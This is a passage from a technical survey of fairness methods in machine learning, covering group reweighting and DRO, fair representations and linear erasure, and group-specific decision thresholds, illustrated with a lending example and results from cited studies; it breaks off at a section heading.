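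The maximum-margin solution is not always unfair. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied when it is. One task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They counted each combination of hair color and gender as a group and weighted the groups equally. Worst-group accuracy here is therefore the lowest true positive or true negative rate for either gender. This is closer to equalized odds than to the per-gender accuracy in the lending example.

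Researchers trained the same network at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest version had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As the network grew, its average error fell but its worst-group error rose above 60%, with the highest error on blond men. The narrow network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, so weights could still shift errors between groups, but the wide networks made no training errors to shift. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models with no training errors.

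Training without weights produced worst-group errors above 50% on CelebA at every network size. Weighting therefore lost most of its effect in the larger networks.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that high-capacity models tend to learn solutions that require memorizing few examples. A network trained to classify hair color can use gender as a shortcut, which works for most people, and memorize the few blond men. If it learned hair color itself, it might have to memorize a larger number of difficult images, spread over all groups. In simulations where 90% of examples fit the shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large ones leveled off near 55%. When only half of the examples fit the shortcut, larger models did better for every group. Weights that lose their effect may therefore do little harm when a dataset's shortcut is weak.

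### Weights that change during training

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a popular training-time method, raises the weight of whichever group is doing worst as training proceeds. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that changing weights can lose their effect in the same way as fixed ones. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.

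The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input xᵢ to the parameters θ. Weighting the examples changes the multiples, but the total change in θ is still a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one θ reachable this way fits every label, so any weighting scheme that drives the training error to zero must end there. Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

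The proof extends to extremely wide neural networks, provided the example weights settle at positive values and training continues long enough. Adding L2 regularization changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Real networks are narrower and stop training sooner, so the result suggests that weights may lose their effect in them but doesn't prove it.

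In experiments with real networks, weighting lost its effect on one dataset but not on another. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained standard image networks until they fit their training data. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9% and ordinary training 60.0%, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

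### What it costs to make weights work

Weights that have lost their effect barely reduce accuracy. In the CelebA experiment, average accuracy was 94.7% with group DRO and 94.8% with ordinary training, but accuracy on the worst group did not improve. Someone comparing only the averages would see almost no loss and miss the lack of benefit. Accuracy losses appear when engineers change the training, the data or the model so that the rare groups benefit.

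The table shows CelebA results from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 and 2020 experiments. The two years used different networks, so the last column gives the drop in accuracy from ordinary training in the same year's experiments. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy in 2019 and 95.4% in 2020.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, trained to convergence (2019) | 94.7% | 41.1% | 0.1 points |
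| Group DRO, strong L2 regularization (2019) | 93.5% | 86.7% | 1.3 points |
| Group DRO, early stopping (2019) | 91.8% | 88.3% | 3.0 points |
| Subsampling, large network (2020) | 88.9% | 84.9% | 6.5 points |
| Fixed weights, narrowest network (2020) | 88.7% | 74.4% | 6.7 points |

Early stopping ends training before the network fits every example. On Waterbirds, group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by 4.1 points and raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 86.0%. Most of the drop came from stopping early, since ordinary training with early stopping also lost 3.5 points. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points and raised worst-group accuracy from 65.7% to 77.7%. These gains may not carry over to harder problems. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmarks of real applications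 where weighting methods did not significantly beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

Strong L2 regularization reduced overall accuracy less on images, by 0.7 points on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy reached 84.6%. The penalty had to be 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, and this approach did not help on MultiNLI.

**Subsampling** cuts every group to the size of the smallest. This left Sagawa and colleagues with only 3.4% of the CelebA images, which probably explains much of the 6.5-point loss. The effect of subsampling does not fade, however, because deleting examples changes what the network has to fit. With subsampling, larger networks did better both on average and for the worst group.

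Average accuracy tends to fall under all these methods. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images, so raising their accuracy from 41% to 88% adds only about 0.4 points to the average, which a small increase in errors among everyone else can cancel. A more general reason is the trade-off between reliance on a shortcut and loss on test data resembling the training data, which *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for high-dimensional regression. Where the shortcut still holds for most people, a model that uses it less can be fairer but less accurate on average.

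These drawbacks affect training-time methods as well as pre-processing. Group DRO, a training-time method, needed early stopping or strong regularization as much as fixed weights do. Some training-time fairness penalties also vanish when a network fits its training data. This loss of effect is therefore a reason to doubt both kinds of method when engineers train a large network to convergence, and it gives neither an advantage in accuracy.

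### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues kept the weights and changed the loss. For margins above a chosen value β, their loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially:

loss = 1 / (m − (β − 1))^α

Under the logistic loss, adding a fixed amount to an example's margin offsets its weight, and that amount becomes negligible relative to the margin as margins grow. Under a loss that decays as 1/m^α, where m is the margin, offsetting a weight w requires multiplying the margin by about w^(1/α), which still matters when margins are large. The limiting direction minimizes Σ wᵢ / mᵢ^α over all separators of length 1, so it depends on the weights. In the four-borrower example with α = 1, the boundary settles at about −0.49 instead of returning to 0.

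The appropriate weights also change. In a simplified setting with α = 1, Wang and colleagues prove good results for weights near the cube of the imbalance, so the weight for a 10-to-1 imbalance would be about 1,000. On CelebA and an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, their loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9 points of test accuracy. They designed the method for populations with a different mix from the training data, so this gain does not measure the accuracy lost on the original mix.

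### Retraining only the last layer

Another approach is to fine-tune only the last layer on held-out data in which the groups are balanced or weighted equally. This requires that the network has already learned useful features, even if its final layer combines them unfairly. The network has not memorized the held-out examples, and the final layer has few parameters, so retraining that layer usually cannot fit them all. Some errors remain, and the weights can still affect how they are distributed among the groups. The engineer needs group labels for the held-out data but not for new applicants.

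Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large the weights should be. They considered two classes, with the rarer one making up a share π of the data, and assumed that each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution. If δ is the number of features per held-out example, the weight on the rarer class that equalizes the two error rates under a squared-error loss is

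(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second is a correction that grows as data become scarce. When the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there are five held-out examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 7. When δ reaches 2π, no weight can equalize the error rates. Tests on CelebA and CIFAR-10 agreed with the general pattern. With only 20 held-out images, the corrected weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual ratio.

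Their formulas also show how much accuracy each option loses. The figures below are for the same 20% example, with the class centers four standard deviations apart.

| Final layer | Error, rarer class | Error, common class | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Balanced by discarding data | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| No weights, decision threshold moved | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

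Discarding data equalizes the errors almost entirely by leveling down, because the layer has too few examples left to learn from. Weighting does better but lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points. Leaving the layer unweighted and moving its threshold until the error rates match lowers accuracy by only 1.0 point, because the layer still learns from all the data without distortion. The calculation favors the threshold because it assumes that the two classes have equally spread-out features and that the engineer can place the threshold exactly.

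## Removing group information from the model's features

Besides changing how much each past borrower counts, the bank can change what the model sees of them by replacing the application form with a fair representation, Z. Ideally, Z keeps what is useful for prediction but is independent of A:

P(Z | A = 1) = P(Z | A = 2)

Every classifier that sees only Z then accepts both groups at the same rate, because it receives the same mix of inputs from each. This is true even of a network that fits its training data perfectly. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on loss still applies.

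### Prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, described each person by their similarity to a small set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the application forms. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the distance d(x, vₖ) from a form x to each prototype vₖ, and assign the person to prototype k with probability Mₖ(x) = e^(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ e^(−d(x, vⱼ)).
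2. Average these probabilities within each group. The parity loss L_z is the sum over prototypes of the difference between the two groups' averages.
3. Reconstruct the form as Σₖ Mₖ(x)·vₖ. The reconstruction loss L_x is the squared error.
4. Predict repayment as ŷ = Σₖ Mₖ(x)·wₖ, where wₖ is a score between 0 and 1 for each prototype. The prediction loss L_y is the usual logistic loss.

Training moves the prototypes and adjusts their scores to minimize a weighted sum of the three losses:

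a·L_z + b·L_x + c·L_y

Parity in the prototypes gives both groups the same average prediction because ŷ is linear in the probabilities. For example, if both groups have an average probability of 30% for a prototype with a score of 0.9 and 70% for one with a score of 0.2, both have an average score of 0.41. A threshold can still produce unequal acceptance rates if one group's scores cluster near the average and the other's are spread out. The bank could avoid this by drawing one prototype at random for each applicant and deciding from that alone, but its decisions would be partly random.

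On the Adult dataset, the average probability of being assigned to any given prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.27 percentage points. To test whether a representation learned for one task could serve another, Zemel and colleagues learned prototypes for predicting income, with age left out of the data, and then trained a linear model to predict age from them. Compared with a model that used the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between the sexes shrank by more than 97%. Their method, learned fair representations, did better overall than massaging and a training-time penalty on three datasets, but it did poorly in later tests on census data.

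### An encoder trained against an adversary

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, used neural networks instead of prototypes. An encoder converts X into Z. A classifier then predicts Y from Z, an adversary predicts A from Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and A together. Because the decoder receives A separately, Z does not have to contain it. The objective is

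α · classification loss + β · reconstruction loss + γ · adversary's success

Training alternates between a gradient step on the encoder, classifier and decoder to lower this sum and a step on the adversary to raise it. For demographic parity, the adversary's success is the share of group 1 it identifies correctly plus the share of group 2 it identifies correctly, minus 1. This gives 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect identification.

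No later classifier can have an acceptance gap larger than the best possible adversary's success, because any classifier's decisions can also be used to predict A. The bank's original model accepted 62% of group 1 and 16% of group 2. Guessing "group 1" for everyone it accepted and "group 2" for everyone it refused would be right for 62% of group 1 and 84% of group 2, a success of 0.46, which equals the acceptance gap. If the best adversary achieves only 0.05 on a representation, no classifier that uses that representation can have a gap above 5 points. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and the objective adds up its success over all four combinations of group and label.

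### Linear erasure

Many engineers start from a large pretrained network and use its embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it summarizes each input. Linear erasure edits these embeddings with a formula, without retraining the network. Let e be an embedding, μ₁ and μ₂ the average embeddings of the two groups, and u the vector of length 1 that points along μ₁ − μ₂. The simplest version subtracts each embedding's component in that direction:

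e′ = e − (u·e)u

The two groups now have the same average embedding, so every linear score w·e′ + b has the same average in both. A linear model trained with squared-error or logistic loss can therefore predict A no better than a constant guess. Engineers need group labels to calculate u but not to edit a new applicant's embedding. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much information about Y lies along u.

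Equal averages do not guarantee demographic parity, even for linear classifiers. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in group 1 and 3 in group 2. A threshold of 1 accepts 16% of group 1 and 37% of group 2. A nonlinear model can also use the difference in spread to predict A. If the groups were the same size, it would be correct 74% of the time by guessing "group 2" whenever the score is more than 1.57 from zero.

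### Why protecting every later task loses accuracy

A single fair classifier needs only its own decisions to be balanced, and it can use features that reveal A as long as their effects on the acceptance rates cancel out. A fair representation has to prevent anyone from using those features to treat the groups differently. Suppose the bank has 100 applicants from each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Share who repay |
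|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing job | 40 | 10 | 90% |
| Long-standing business | 10 | 40 | 90% |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 10% |

The most accurate classifier accepts everyone with a long-standing job or business. It is right 90% of the time and accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity with no loss of accuracy. But the form contains a lot of information about A, since 80% of people with a long-standing job are in group 1. Another lender could use the form to accept only people with a long-standing job, who make up 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 2.

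An encoder that sees only the form can prevent this only by making job holders and business owners indistinguishable. Deleting both features lowers accuracy on the loan task from 90% to 50%. Merging them into one value, "job or business", keeps accuracy at 90% but may reduce it on later tasks. Suppose 90% of business owners and 10% of everyone else would buy accounting software. A model can predict who will buy it with 90% accuracy from the original form, but only 70% from the merged one, which is no better than predicting that nobody will. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) explains that, in general, accuracy falls because each value of Z mixes people with different probabilities of Y.

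An encoder that also takes A as input can merge people more selectively, but it still cannot serve every task. Suppose half of each group earns a high income, and all the high earners will repay but none of the low earners will. The people who will move house within a year are the high earners in group 1 and the low earners in group 2. For either task, a classifier given both income and group could be 100% accurate and satisfy parity, since half of each group repays and half of each group moves.

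A representation Z that is independent of A must pool equal shares of the two groups at every value of Z. Pooling the high earners of both groups keeps repayment fully predictable but reduces accuracy on moves to 50%. Pooling the high earners of one group with the low earners of the other keeps moves fully predictable but reduces accuracy on repayment to 50%. No mixture of the two averages more than 75% across both tasks, so using one fair representation for both lowers average accuracy by 25 points compared with two separate fair classifiers.

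By the same reasoning, if the bank knows the task in advance and cares about no other, it can in principle remove A without losing more accuracy than parity requires. This is because the decisions of a classifier that satisfies parity are themselves a fair representation, with only two values. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) tries to keep as much information as parity allows by matching people across groups who have similar relative positions within their own groups, then replacing each matched set with its average.

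In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) state that methods for learning fair representations typically have worse accuracy trade-offs than other methods because they solve this harder problem. They did not test such methods, but their experiments show that deep networks can reach parity in a very different way. They trained image networks on CelebA with a penalty on demographic disparity, using 72 pairs of target and sensitive attributes and 12 penalty strengths for each pair. They then used a linear model to try to predict the sensitive attribute from each network's last layer.

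In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the sensitive attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. In one case, gender became recoverable with 98% accuracy. Networks trained on massaged labels behaved similarly. These networks made their decisions more equal by separating the groups more clearly internally, whereas a fair representation makes the groups harder to distinguish.

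### What erasure did to a face recognition model

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, measured the accuracy lost when they removed gender from face embeddings. Their network identified people by matching each photograph to the most similar one in a gallery. They added a second network that transformed the embeddings so that a gender predictor would classify either men as female or women as male.

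| | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Gap | Gender predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 points | 97.4% |
| Strongest penalty, men's images | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 points | 56.0% |
| Strongest penalty, women's images | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 points | 44.0% |

The penalty on men's images narrowed the gap only because accuracy fell more for men (6.4 points) than for women (3.6 points). The penalty on women's images also lowered accuracy for both groups, and it nearly doubled the gap. Gender helps to tell faces apart, so removing information about it may reduce accuracy more here than in tasks where gender has little to do with the label.

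Cherepanova and colleagues also point out that a representation without A conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. A group's acceptance rate is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their acceptance rates can be equal only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The bank would then accept defaulters as often as repayers. Any useful classifier trained on a representation without group information must therefore have different error rates in the two groups. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can exactly guarantee seven measures of group fairness when the measures are compatible, and can guarantee them only approximately otherwise.

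### When a later model recovers the group

The guarantee for adversarial training assumes the best possible adversary, but the one engineers train may be weaker. Madras and colleagues warn that a weak adversary leads the data's owner to underestimate how much a later user could discriminate. The gender predictor that scored 44% in the table above had ended up labeling every face male, so labeling every face female would have scored 56%. Its low accuracy shows that the second network defeated this particular predictor, but not that the embeddings contain no information about gender. A larger network, or one trained afresh on the finished embeddings, might still predict gender from them.

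Zemel and colleagues tested their prototypes with a linear predictor of A and acknowledged that the result was specific to that kind of predictor. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes this as a problem for regulators too, because the benefit depends critically on how completely the links to A have been removed, which auditors have to certify.

Combining data can also restore information about A. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair yet allow complete discrimination when used together. Suppose one column records a coin toss for each person, and another repeats the result for group 1 and reverses it for group 2. Neither column alone contains any information about A, but the two agree for everyone in group 1 and disagree for everyone in group 2. A bank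 that releases a fair representation therefore cannot promise that it will stay fair once a lender adds other records.

### Why no representation is fair for every population

A representation that is independent of A in one population may not be independent of it in another. In the lending example, "job or business" describes half of each group. At a branch where it describes 70% of group 1's applicants and 30% of group 2's, a lender that accepts only those applicants will have a 40-point gap in acceptance rates between the groups.

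Lechner and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable, and they call the attempt to guarantee fairness for different tasks "basically a futile effort". Any classifier that accepts some people and refuses others must accept someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. In a population made up only of people like those two, it accepts everyone from the first group and nobody from the second. A representation can therefore guarantee demographic parity in every population only if it gives everyone the same value, which makes it useless for prediction.

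The proof uses an extreme population, and real populations may change much less. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a branch with 80 and 37 applicants. A change in group sizes does not by itself disturb parity, because parity compares rates within each group. The gap reappears when the mix of people within a group changes. Lechner and colleagues also accept that parity is achievable when the designer knows the population and it stays fixed, conditions that most earlier papers had assumed.

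They prove a limit for equalized odds that holds even in a fixed population. Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction of two different outcomes, such as repaying a loan and buying insurance. A malicious lender could then grant loans to exactly the people who would buy insurance. If the representation guarantees equalized odds for every classifier on both tasks, this rule must satisfy equalized odds for loans, and offering insurance to exactly the people who would repay a loan must satisfy it for insurance. Both can hold only if the groups have equal base rates on both outcomes. The theorem assumes perfect accuracy on both tasks, so it does not show how much accuracy a real representation would have to give up.

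### Tailoring the transformation to one task

If protecting every task causes the extra loss of accuracy, a method that protects only one should lose less. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) developed such a method in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* for data that others will use to train models of their choice.

They measure dependence with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, the highest correlation that any function of the features can have with any function of A. It is zero only if the features and A are independent. A classifier's output is a function of the features, so its correlation with A cannot be higher than the features' correlation with A. In the job and business example, the form has a correlation of 0.42 with the group, while the best loan decision has a correlation of zero. Penalizing the form's correlation would therefore remove information even though the decision is already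 fair.

Sohn and colleagues train a converter, a network that alters each person's features, to minimize

classification loss + λ · correlation between the classifier's output and A

subject to a limit on how far the features may move. The classifier in this formula trains on the converted data to predict Y, with no fairness penalty, much as an outside user's model would. The converter alone has to make its output fair. A third network estimates the correlation, and training alternates among the three. The converter can also change the training labels within a set limit.

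Other models trained on the converted data will provably also be fairer if the classifier used to train the converter is flexible enough to represent those models, its own fairness improves enough, and small changes in the input do not cause abrupt changes in the output. Boosted decision trees break the last condition, and including them generally made results less consistent across models.

Sohn and colleagues tested the task-tailored method on Adult and on two newer census datasets, about employment and public health insurance. They trained five kinds of model on the converted data, including a neural network, and repeated each experiment five times. They compared the method with four other pre-processing methods: reweighing, randomizing labels, generating synthetic data, and blending data from people in different groups. The task-tailored method generally had slightly better trade-off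 curves.

The method still reduced accuracy considerably at its strongest settings. On the insurance data, the neural network had an AUC of 0.725 without mitigation. When the labels were left unchanged, its AUC fell to 0.715, 0.674 and then 0.658 as the converter was allowed to alter the features more. The random forest's AUC rose from 0.727 to 0.731 at the weakest setting, then fell to 0.706 and 0.678.

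The losses were smaller on CelebA, where the converter altered photographs and the task was to recognize blond hair, with equalized odds as the fairness target. A smaller network trained on the converted images had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.981 on the originals, and its disparity score fell from 0.342 to 0.113. An earlier method, which trains the converter against a fixed classifier, made that classifier fairer but not the newly trained network. The new converter worked partly by lightening men's hair and darkening women's, and large changes could visibly distort the photographs.

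These experiments did not compare the method with a prototype method or an adversarial encoder, so they do not directly show how much more accuracy it retains than full erasure. The closest comparison was a small simulation against two older methods that align the groups' feature distributions, in which the task-tailored method balanced accuracy and fairness better.

Sohn and colleagues also compared their method with two training-time methods on the three tabular datasets. One added a similar correlation penalty to a neural network's loss, and the other combined several classifiers into a randomized one that meets a fairness constraint. Overall, the training-time methods had "slightly more efficient trade-off curves". Sohn and colleagues found this unsurprising because these methods optimize the classifier directly.

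This result supports the claim that pre-processing loses more accuracy than training-time methods, even though the researchers who reported it were proposing a pre-processing method. But they show the comparison only as curves, without stating the average difference, and did not repeat it on images. The result suggests that most of the disadvantage can disappear when pre-processing is designed for a single known task.

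### When someone else trains the model

Supporters of fair representations accept some loss of accuracy because whoever releases data may not control how others use it. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial body transforming the data before companies train classifiers on it. Madras and colleagues considered two kinds of data buyer, one that cares only about accuracy and one that wants to discriminate. A training-time method protects against neither, because the buyer can leave it out. Sohn and colleagues add that pre-processing does not depend on the recipient's expertise or good faith.

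Task-tailored data offer weaker protection than a full fair representation, because a recipient can use them for a different task or deliberately discriminate. They also require continued cooperation, because Sohn and colleagues' converter has to transform each new applicant's features as well as the training data, and this requires the applicant's group membership. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates distribution when recipients have no access to the converter. A bank that trains its own model and makes its own decisions does not need to guard against outside users, so it has little reason to give up accuracy for the stronger protection of a full fair representation.

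## Adjusting a trained model's decisions with group thresholds

A bank can leave its data and model as they are and change only the score threshold for each group. For demographic parity, it chooses an acceptance rate, say 39%, and sets each group's threshold at the score that 39% of the group exceeds. For equal opportunity, it chooses a true positive rate and sets the thresholds the same way, using only past borrowers who repaid. Equalized odds is harder because, with one threshold per group, both the true positive rate and the false positive rate have to match across groups.

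The usual solution comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The method leaves the trained model unchanged and needs only each past borrower's score, group and outcome. It doesn't use the application form, so it works the same way for a small regression model and a large neural network.

### ROC curves and their hulls

Each threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. At a very high threshold, the bank accepts nobody and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, both rise, until the bank accepts everyone and both are 100%. Plotting these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical, gives the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The closer the curve comes to the top left corner, the better the score separates repayers from defaulters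 in that group.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, though their thresholds may differ. If the two groups' ROC curves cross, the bank can set each group's threshold to reach the crossing point. But the curves may meet only at the ends, where the bank accepts nobody or everybody, and a crossing elsewhere may still be a poor choice.

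Choosing between two thresholds at random gives the bank more options. Suppose that in group 1 a threshold of 0.6 gives a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60%, while a threshold of 0.4 gives 30% and 90%. If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which threshold to use, the rates average 20% and 75%. The coin affects only applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.6, since those above 0.6 always get the loan and those below 0.4 never do. By changing the probability of using each threshold, the bank can reach any pair of rates on the straight line between the original two pairs.

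The pairs of true and false positive rates that the bank can reach for a group by mixing thresholds form the convex hull of the group's ROC curve, which is the region between the diagonal and the curve with any dents filled in. A pair is available to both groups only if it lies in both hulls. The upper edge of this overlap follows whichever group's hull is lower, so the group for which the score works worst limits the rates the bank can achieve for both.

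### Finding the best shared pair of rates

Within the overlap, the bank looks for the pair of rates with the lowest expected loss:

loss = c_FP · P(Y = 0) · FPR + c_FN · P(Y = 1) · (1 − TPR)

Here c_FP is the cost of a bad loan and c_FN is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. If both are 1, the loss equals the error rate.

The calculation is easiest when the bank has only the model's yes-or-no decisions. Let a be the probability of lending to someone the model accepts, and b the probability of lending to someone it refuses. A group's new rates are

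new FPR = a · FPR + b · (1 − FPR)

new TPR = a · TPR + b · (1 − TPR)

Each group has its own a and b, which makes four unknowns. The rates and the loss are linear in these unknowns, so finding the best values is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves exactly. The constraints require the two groups' new rates to match and every probability to lie between 0 and 1.

In the lending example, group 1 had a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 90%, and group 2 had 5% and 60%. The best rates the two groups can share are a false positive rate of 14.2% and a true positive rate of 63.9%. To reach them, the bank randomly rejects 29% of the group 1 applicants the model accepts (about 18 of 62) and randomly approves 10% of the group 2 applicants the model rejects (about 8 of 84). Accuracy falls from 87% to 77%.

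Part of this large loss of accuracy comes from discarding the scores. With scores, the bank can change the decisions nearest the threshold instead of picking from all applicants. Hardt and colleagues solve this version with a numerical search over the region where the groups' hulls overlap. Cruz and Hardt turn it back into a linear program by describing each hull as a polygon.

Hardt and colleagues tested several fairness criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, and defined its maximum profit as what it would earn by setting the most profitable threshold for each group. The lender earned 99.3% of that maximum with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds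 reduced profit nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because the score was most accurate for white borrowers, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. These figures are shares of profit, so they are a poor guide to how many more decisions would be wrong.

### Decisions by coin toss

Demographic parity and equal opportunity don't need random decisions if the scores have few ties, because each criterion equalizes only one rate across groups, and each group's threshold can be set to reach any value of that rate. Exact equalized odds usually needs random decisions, at least for the group that the model predicts better, so two applicants from that group with identical applications can get different decisions.

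Randomness also makes the system harder to test. Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, includes a threshold method that can randomize decisions in this way. Narla (2026) found in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that the method's results changed between otherwise identical runs until he fixed the random seed used for its predictions.

A bank can avoid randomized decisions by allowing only one threshold per group, as Delaney and colleagues' toolkit does by default. They acknowledge that Cruz and Hardt's randomized thresholds give better results for equalized odds. The toolkit searches combinations of thresholds across groups, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of groups. On the Adult dataset, the search took 0.8 seconds with four racial groups and 43 seconds with five. Searching this way lets the user choose almost any measure of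 performance or fairness that depends on counts of correct and incorrect decisions.

### Exact and approximate equality

Much of the accuracy lost to equalized odds can come from requiring exact equality. Suppose two groups are the same size and half the people in each would repay a loan. The model has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.8 on group 1, and rates of 0.2 and 0.7 on group 2. Because half of each group would repay, a group's error rate is the average of its false positive and false negative rates, so the model is wrong for 15% of group 1 and 25% of group 2.

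| Largest gap allowed | Group 1, FPR and TPR | Group 2, FPR and TPR | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.70 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 and 0.75 | 0.20 and 0.70 | 22.5% |
| 0 (exact) | 0.20 and 0.70 | 0.20 and 0.70 | 25% |

The bank can't make group 2's decisions more accurate with this model, so exact equality requires moving group 1 to group 2's rates. If the bank has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, then for every 100 applicants in group 1, it must refuse about 7 of the 45 the model would accept and accept about 7 of the 55 the model would refuse. This is pure leveling down, because group 2 gains nothing. Allowing a gap of 0.05 between the groups' rates halves the harm to group 1.

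Cruz and Hardt's linear program allows approximate equality by giving each group its own pair of rates. Each pair must lie in that group's hull, and no two groups may differ by more than r on either rate. Setting r to 0 gives exact equalized odds, and setting it to 1 removes the limit on differences. In their illustration, exact equality required random decisions, but allowing a gap of 0.05 moved every group's rates back to the edge of its own hull and made randomization unnecessary.

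Popular software packages lacked an efficient way to do this, which helps explain why earlier comparisons evaluated methods at different disparity levels. In the example above, comparing thresholds set for exact equality with a method that leaves a gap of 0.05 would attribute 5 points of error to the thresholds instead of 2.5.

The linear program is also easy to solve exactly, whereas adding a fairness penalty to a network's loss creates a difficult optimization problem. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports that training-time methods can reach higher accuracy than post-processing but usually cannot reduce disparities as far, probably because of this difficulty. How well the thresholded decisions compare with those of any other possible classifier depends on how close the score is to Bayes-optimal.

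### Reject-option classification and calibrated equalized odds

Reject-option classification changes only the decisions that the model is least sure about. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) describe the rule in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*. The bank chooses a margin θ around the usual threshold of 0.5. It accepts everyone from the disadvantaged group whose score falls within the margin, refuses everyone from the advantaged group whose score does, and keeps the model's decisions for everyone else.

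This amounts to group thresholds of 0.5 − θ and 0.5 + θ, or 0.4 and 0.6 when θ = 0.1. The rule needs no randomness and is easy to explain, but the bank cannot lower one group's threshold without raising the other's by the same amount. With only one number to adjust, it generally cannot match both error rates.

Lohia and colleagues compared reject-option classification with equalized-odds post-processing and their own method on six combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Reject-option classification came closer to equal acceptance rates than their method in five of the six, but both older methods sometimes increased the share of people whose decision would change if only their group changed.

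Calibrated equalized odds is for cases where people use the score itself. A score is calibrated within each group if, for example, 60% of the people in that group who score 0.6 repay. Judges and doctors rely on calibration when they read a risk score, but an imperfect score cannot be calibrated within each group and also satisfy equalized odds when base rates differ between groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, keep calibration and equalize only one measure of error, such as the average of 1 − score among people who repay.

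Their method withholds information from the better-served group. With probability α, it replaces a person's score with the group's base rate:

α = (other group's error − this group's error) / (error if everyone got the base rate − this group's error)

Suppose the better-served group has a base rate of 50% and an error of 0.2, and the other group's error is 0.3. Giving everyone in the better-served group a score of 0.5 would raise its error to 0.5, so matching the other group's error requires α = (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 1/3. A randomly chosen third of the better-served group would get a score of 0.5, whatever their applications contained.

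Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method can do better if it must both preserve calibration and equalize one error rate across groups, but they consider the result unsatisfactory. The method helps nobody in the worse-served group, and equalizing one error rate can widen the gap in the other. On Adult, the method matched false negative rates between men and women but increased the difference in false positive rates. On COMPAS, it could not match false positive rates at all, because the scores for white defendants would have had to be worse than giving all of them the base rate. Pleiss and colleagues suggest choosing either calibration or equal error rates instead of a weakened form of both.

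### When the bank cannot use the group

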